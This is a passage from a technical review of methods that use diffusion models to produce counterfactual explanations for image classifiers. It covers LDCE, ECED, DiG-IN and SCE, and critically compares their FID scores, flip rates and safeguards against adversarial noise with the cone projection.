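Each new gradient gets a weight of 1%, and the weights of older ones shrink gradually. The average starts at zero, and after 100 steps the weights add up to only 63%. Vaeth and colleagues chose this to keep guidance weak at the start, when the image is almost pure noise. If part of the gradient is random and independent at each step, the averaging eventually makes that part about 14 times smaller, while a steady part keeps its full size.

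The average brought $S_g$ to the level of the noise-aware classifier during the first half of the noise steps. Some of this improvement comes from averaging itself, since two successive averages differ by only 1% of the difference between the new gradient and the old average. A low $S_g$ doesn't show that a gradient is meaningful, because a fixed pattern of static would have an $S_g$ of zero. Adam, the optimisation rule that worked in *GradCheck*, made $S_g$ worse at high noise because it also rescales the gradients.

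The generated images are more informative. Vaeth and colleagues computed a *class FID*, which compares the generated images only with real images of the chosen class. Averaging gave the best class FID of all their settings, 13.9, which was better than that of the noise-aware classifier with ordinary guidance. The overall FID was 29.37. On a version of their sports-ball dataset, averaging lowered the class FID from 155.19 without guidance to 18.52 and raised the share of images classified as baseballs from 29.63% to 91.05%. On 256-by-256-pixel faces, with a diffusion model that other researchers had trained, it lowered the class FID by 7.52.

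These datasets are simple. Each diffusion model could draw only faces or balls, and all the classifiers shared one design. Vaeth and colleagues also checked the class of the generated images with the guiding classifier itself, a test that can't reveal adversarial noise. Averaging removes the erratic part of a gradient, but not an adversarial direction that stays the same from step to step. The visible features still have to come from the diffusion model and any steady, visible component of the target's gradient. Vaeth and colleagues generated images from noise and did not compare their method with the cone projection, so their results don't show whether averaging could turn the ladybug into a weevil.

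### Keeping gradients that agree with the diffusion model

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* introduces a method of the same name, LDCE, which uses a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses a photograph into a small grid with a few numbers at each position, the diffusion model denoises the grid, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. Compression alone doesn't prevent adversarial changes. According to the paper's preprint, following a classifier's gradient in the compressed space without diffusion produced only imperceptible changes. With diffusion, the changes became visible, but the pictures were blurry and unrealistic.

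LDCE therefore filters the gradient. A diffusion model that accepts class labels or captions contains an *implicit classifier*, whose gradient $r$ is the difference between the model's score with the class and its score without it. Ganz and colleagues used the same difference as a reference for training. Let $g$ be the target classifier's gradient with respect to the noisy compressed image. At each grid position $i$, LDCE compares the directions of the two gradients and applies the rule

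$$\tilde g_i=\begin{cases}g_i&\text{if the angle between }g_i\text{ and }r_i\text{ is at most }\gamma,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For ImageNet, the threshold $\gamma$ was 45° with a diffusion model trained on the dataset's class labels and 50° with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from captions. It was 45° for flowers and pets. For faces, it was 55° in the preprint and 90° in the published version. A 90° threshold keeps the gradient wherever the two directions don't oppose each other. The filtered gradient and a penalty for distance from the original photograph then guide the diffusion model's prediction made without a class.

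The researchers tested this rule on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The flip rate in the table is the share of pictures the classifier assigns to the new class.

| Diffusion model | Consensus rule | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels | no | 21.70 | 98.4% |
| Trained on class labels | yes | 14.03 | 83.1% |
| Stable Diffusion | no | 38.0 | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | yes | 21.0 | 84.4% |

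The rule makes the pictures much more realistic, but about 15% fewer of them are classified as the new class, so it must remove some of what changes the classifier's answer. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* acknowledges that the rule can suppress the target's signal, and recommends making several pictures with different random noise. It claims, however, that the rule can't add features, whereas a robust surrogate can.

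This is true of each number in the gradient, since every $g_i$ that is kept comes from the target. But choosing which numbers to keep also adds information. Suppose the target's gradient is pure noise. In Stable Diffusion, each grid position holds four numbers, and a random direction in four dimensions lies within 50° of a given direction about 12% of the time. The rule keeps exactly those positions where the noise points towards the new class. If all positions have equal weight, the filtered noise has a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the diffusion model's class signal.

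That is enough to draw the class if the signal stays the same from step to step while the noise changes. Over 100 equal steps, the part along the class signal adds up to 26 and the random remainder to about 10. In this extreme case, LDCE could produce a recognisable zebra for a classifier that has learned nothing about zebras. A trained classifier isn't random, but this possibility is a reason to repeat the experiment with random weights in the target classifier before attributing every visible feature to the trained one.

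The researchers tested some of their findings on other images. LDCE's counterfactuals suggested that ResNet-50 misclassifies young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads, painted wooden spoons because they resemble maracas, and closed sandals because they resemble running shoes. In small sets of internet photographs with these characteristics, the classifier got 88%, 74% and 48% wrong. Retraining its last layer with 25 photographs of each kind lowered the error rates on the rest by 40%, 32% and 16%.

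The diffusion model would probably give a bald eagle a white head whatever the classifier had learned, so the counterfactual alone is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that feature. ResNet-50 does often misclassify photographs of young eagles, so the counterfactual is useful even if the white head came from the diffusion model. Testing photographs of adult eagles from the same sources would have shown how much of the error is due to age.

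For faces, LDCE added glasses when it changed "young" to "old". The researchers used a separate image-editing model to add glasses to 50 young people and remove them from 50 older ones. The classifier's output moved towards "old" by 7.6% in the first group and towards "young" by 8.7% in the second. They also restored the original pixels in regions of two finished counterfactuals. Restoring the regions with visible changes affected the class probability most. As with the monarch's wings, this test can't separate the effect of a visible feature from that of noise in the same place.

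### Pruning the gradient by location

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, use a heatmap of the original photograph to decide where the picture may change. Their method, ECED, works in three stages:

1. Compute a heatmap of the regions that support the classifier's original answer, using an existing method called Score-CAM. Mark every pixel with a value above 0.5 as foreground.
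2. Adjust the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that it reproduces the background of the photograph accurately.
3. Redraw the foreground repeatedly with Stable Diffusion, which receives the new class as a caption. After each attempt, compute the target classifier's gradient with respect to the compressed image, set it to zero in the background, and use the rest to adjust the starting point for the next attempt.

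Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient $v$ is always less than 90° from the full gradient $u$, so that following it still lowers the classifier's loss for small enough steps. The reason is simple. Setting entries to zero leaves the others unchanged, which gives

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

If the foreground contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the angle is 60° and the loss falls half as fast. If it contains none, no gradient remains to follow. The result concerns only the target's loss, which adversarial noise also lowers.

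Pruning removes hidden patterns from the background but leaves them in the foreground. Luu and colleagues argue that confining the changes to a smaller region still makes them more meaningful, because the attack takes more steps to change the classifier's answer and adds more of the classifier's gradient to the object. However, a longer attack can accumulate noise as well as visible features. Raising the heatmap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the changes sparser but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95% on 100 images.

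In this method, the caption can supply most of the recognizable content. For example, Stable Diffusion has learned what a cheetah looks like and could draw its spots without the classifier. Luu and colleagues check the finished pictures with Score-CAM, which highlights the altered features as support for the new class. This is a weak test because Score-CAM also helped choose where those features could appear.

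The mask can also hide faults in how the classifier uses the rest of the picture, because it comes from the evidence for the *original* class. For example, if a classifier associates bees with flowers, but the heatmap for the original insect covers only its body, the method can't add a flower beside it.

### Searching the inputs of a text-to-image model

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, leave the denoising steps alone and change what goes into them. They use Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the image depends only on the starting noise $z_T$ and the codes that represent the caption. Each step $t$ has its own caption code $C_t$ and its own code $\varnothing_t$ for an empty caption. The search solves

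$$\min_{z_T,\,C_t,\,\varnothing_t}\;L\Big(\mathcal{D}\big(z_0(z_T,C_t,\varnothing_t)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder and $L$ is any loss computed on the finished image. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the decoder and the entire diffusion process. To fit this into memory, the method recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them.

The search never changes pixels directly, so every candidate is an output of Stable Diffusion. This makes adversarial noise harder to produce but still possible, because the search can adjust a separate set of codes at each step. The method needs no training when applied to a new classifier.

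To make a counterfactual, Augustin and colleagues have a captioning model describe the photograph, then find the noise and codes that reproduce it. They replace the old class name in the caption with the new one, so "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach", and reuse parts of the original computation to preserve the layout. Then the search adjusts the inputs to raise the target's probability and keep the background close to the original.

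The edited caption may therefore produce a recognisable cat before the target classifier is used. Augustin and colleagues note that these first versions contain more changes than necessary and that the classifier often gives them a low probability. Comparing the final picture with the first version, rather than only with the photograph, would separate the contribution of the classifier's gradient from that of Stable Diffusion.

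Another experiment in *DiG-IN* reduces this problem by using two classifiers. The search maximises the difference between their probabilities for the same class, so a typical example doesn't help if both classifiers recognise it. Augustin and colleagues applied this to a robust vision transformer and a standard one of the same design. The resulting objects kept their shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The robust network became more confident in the class, while the standard network gave it a probability of practically zero.

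This result also suggests that the standard network relied on texture more than the robust one did. Texture is often visible, so the robust surrogate in the cone projection may leave out features that a person could have recognised, as well as hidden noise.

The same search revealed mistakes that CLIP makes when it classifies images by comparing them with class names. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of these things that caused the same mistakes, so noise from the search can't be the only cause.

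### A smoothed copy of the target

Bender and colleagues' method, SCE, uses a distilled copy of the target as a surrogate. This copy is trained on the target's outputs, so SCE doesn't use a label-trained robust surrogate either.

In the example with three directions of change, a good copy would ignore the visible feature that the target ignores, because the target's outputs don't depend on it. The smoothing should also weaken the hidden direction. But if two features always occur together in the training images, the target's outputs don't show which one the target uses, and the copy may rely on the wrong one.

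Of the methods without a label-trained surrogate, SCE has the most direct evidence for faithfulness, since Bender and colleagues tested it with planted features. SCE uses a copy of the target classifier, and a developer has to train a new copy for each classifier. On the Square task, SCE almost always failed without the copy, so the diffusion model achieved little there with the target's own gradient.

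### Why hidden units are harder

A *hidden unit* is one of the many numbers a network computes on the way to its class scores. A developer may want to know what a single hidden unit responds to, but the cone projection can't show this because it needs the gradient of the same quantity in both the target and the surrogate. Both networks have an output for "monarch" because they learned from the same labels, but those labels don't assign a meaning to, say, unit 300 of a hidden layer. Even the numbering of units is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connecting weights leaves every output unchanged. The surrogate therefore has no matching unit whose gradient could be projected.

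Searching the surrogate for the unit whose activation correlates best with that of the target's unit across many photographs may not find the same feature. For example, a unit that detects cats' ears correlates with one that detects their tails. The surrogate may also spread the feature over many units, or not represent it at all if it is non-robust. A smoothed copy looks more promising, because one could train an extra output to match the unit's activation.

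Consensus guidance has a similar difficulty because its reference requires a label or caption, and a hidden unit has neither. Luu and colleagues also need a class name for their caption. ACE's filter and the moving average require only a gradient, so they could work with a unit's activation in place of a class score, but neither provides a reference for which feature to draw.

*DiG-IN* can visualise hidden units directly because its loss can be any function of the finished image. Augustin and colleagues generate images that maximise or minimise a unit's activation, and can start from an existing photograph to make a "neuron counterfactual". Earlier researchers had used heatmaps and attacks on one unit of a ResNet-50 to label it as a spurious feature for "fiddler crab". The images from *DiG-IN* associated that unit with sand.

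Without a surrogate, Stable Diffusion alone determines which images look natural. This avoids the need for a matching unit, but an image that strongly activates a unit can contain many things the unit doesn't respond to. Comparing the maximising and minimising images helps to identify what it does respond to. A unit also has no equivalent of a change of class, so the search has no criterion for when the change is large enough. The developer would still need to measure the unit's activation on real photographs with and without sand.

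### Comparisons with the cone projection

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* contains the closest comparison, because it applies LDCE and the cone projection to the same target, a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. It reports both ordinary FID and *split FID*, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced because leaving a photograph unchanged improves ordinary FID. To compute split FID, they divide the photographs into two groups and compare counterfactuals made from one group with the originals in the other.

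The preprint and the published version report the same figures for LDCE but very different ones for DVCE, the method that uses the cone projection. The distance in the table is the Euclidean length of the change.

| Method | FID | Split FID | Flip rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone projection, preprint | 23.94 | 28.99 | 84.0% | 24 |
| Cone projection, published | 15.1 | 21.14 | 99.6% | 38 |
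| LDCE with class labels | 14.03 | 19.25 | 83.1% | 42 |
| LDCE with Stable Diffusion | 21.0 | 26.50 | 84.4% | 41 |

The cone projection's distance is larger in the published version, which suggests that the researchers strengthened its guidance. In the preprint's results, LDCE with class labels produces far more realistic images than the cone projection and changes the class about as often. In the published results, LDCE's FID is only slightly better, while the cone projection changes the class much more often and stays slightly closer to the photographs. The published comparison therefore doesn't show that LDCE is better overall.

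DVCE and LDCE have the same target but use different diffusion models. DVCE uses one that works on pixels and receives no class label, whereas LDCE uses latent models with labels or captions. A difference in FID could therefore come from the diffusion model rather than the method that filters the gradient. Isolating the filter's effect would require applying the cone projection and the consensus rule to the same diffusion model.

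Luu and colleagues compare their method with the cone projection on three pairs of ImageNet classes. The table also includes ACE with its Euclidean penalty and LDCE with class labels, which other researchers tested on the same pairs. Each cell gives FID, then the flip rate.

| Classes | Cone projection, Swin Transformer | ECED, ResNet-50 | ACE, ResNet-50 | LDCE, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 124.9 / 83.0% | 63.1 / 98.5% | 67.7 / 81.0% | 93.6 / 88.0% |
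| Cheetah and cougar | 122.3 / 100% | 47.0 / 100% | 74.1 / 95.0% | 71.0 / 100% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 163.2 / 100% | 44.3 / 100% | 107.3 / 97.0% | 102.3 / 99.0% |

The cone projection explained a Swin Transformer and the other methods a ResNet-50, so the different classifiers may account for part of the difference in results. ECED also has an advantage on FID because it preserves the background of the original photograph. Its split FID is also lower than the cone projection's on all three pairs, which suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the advantage, but the methods were still explaining different classifiers.

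Researchers disagree on whether a picture should stay close to its original by every measure. Jeanneret et al. and Luu et al. count high similarity between the internal features of the two images as good, while *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* counts low similarity as good, on the grounds that it shows a meaningful change. Average ranks based on this measure can therefore reverse for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

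The reported running times call for similar caution. In the preprint of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, four pictures took 156 seconds with LDCE and 210 seconds with the cone projection, while ACE took 184 seconds for one. Luu and colleagues report about 150 seconds per picture for their method, 52 for the cone projection and 184 for ACE. The last two figures match the preprint's times per picture, even though Luu and colleagues used a different graphics card.

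The published results for LDCE also include a control for flip rates. The sparse method of Boreiko and colleagues generated its images with a robust ResNet-50 alone, so the standard classifier had no influence on them. Its flip rate was 83.8%, slightly higher than the 83.1% for LDCE with class labels. If both rates were measured on the standard ResNet-50, as the comparison implies, images made without a classifier's gradient can change its prediction this often.
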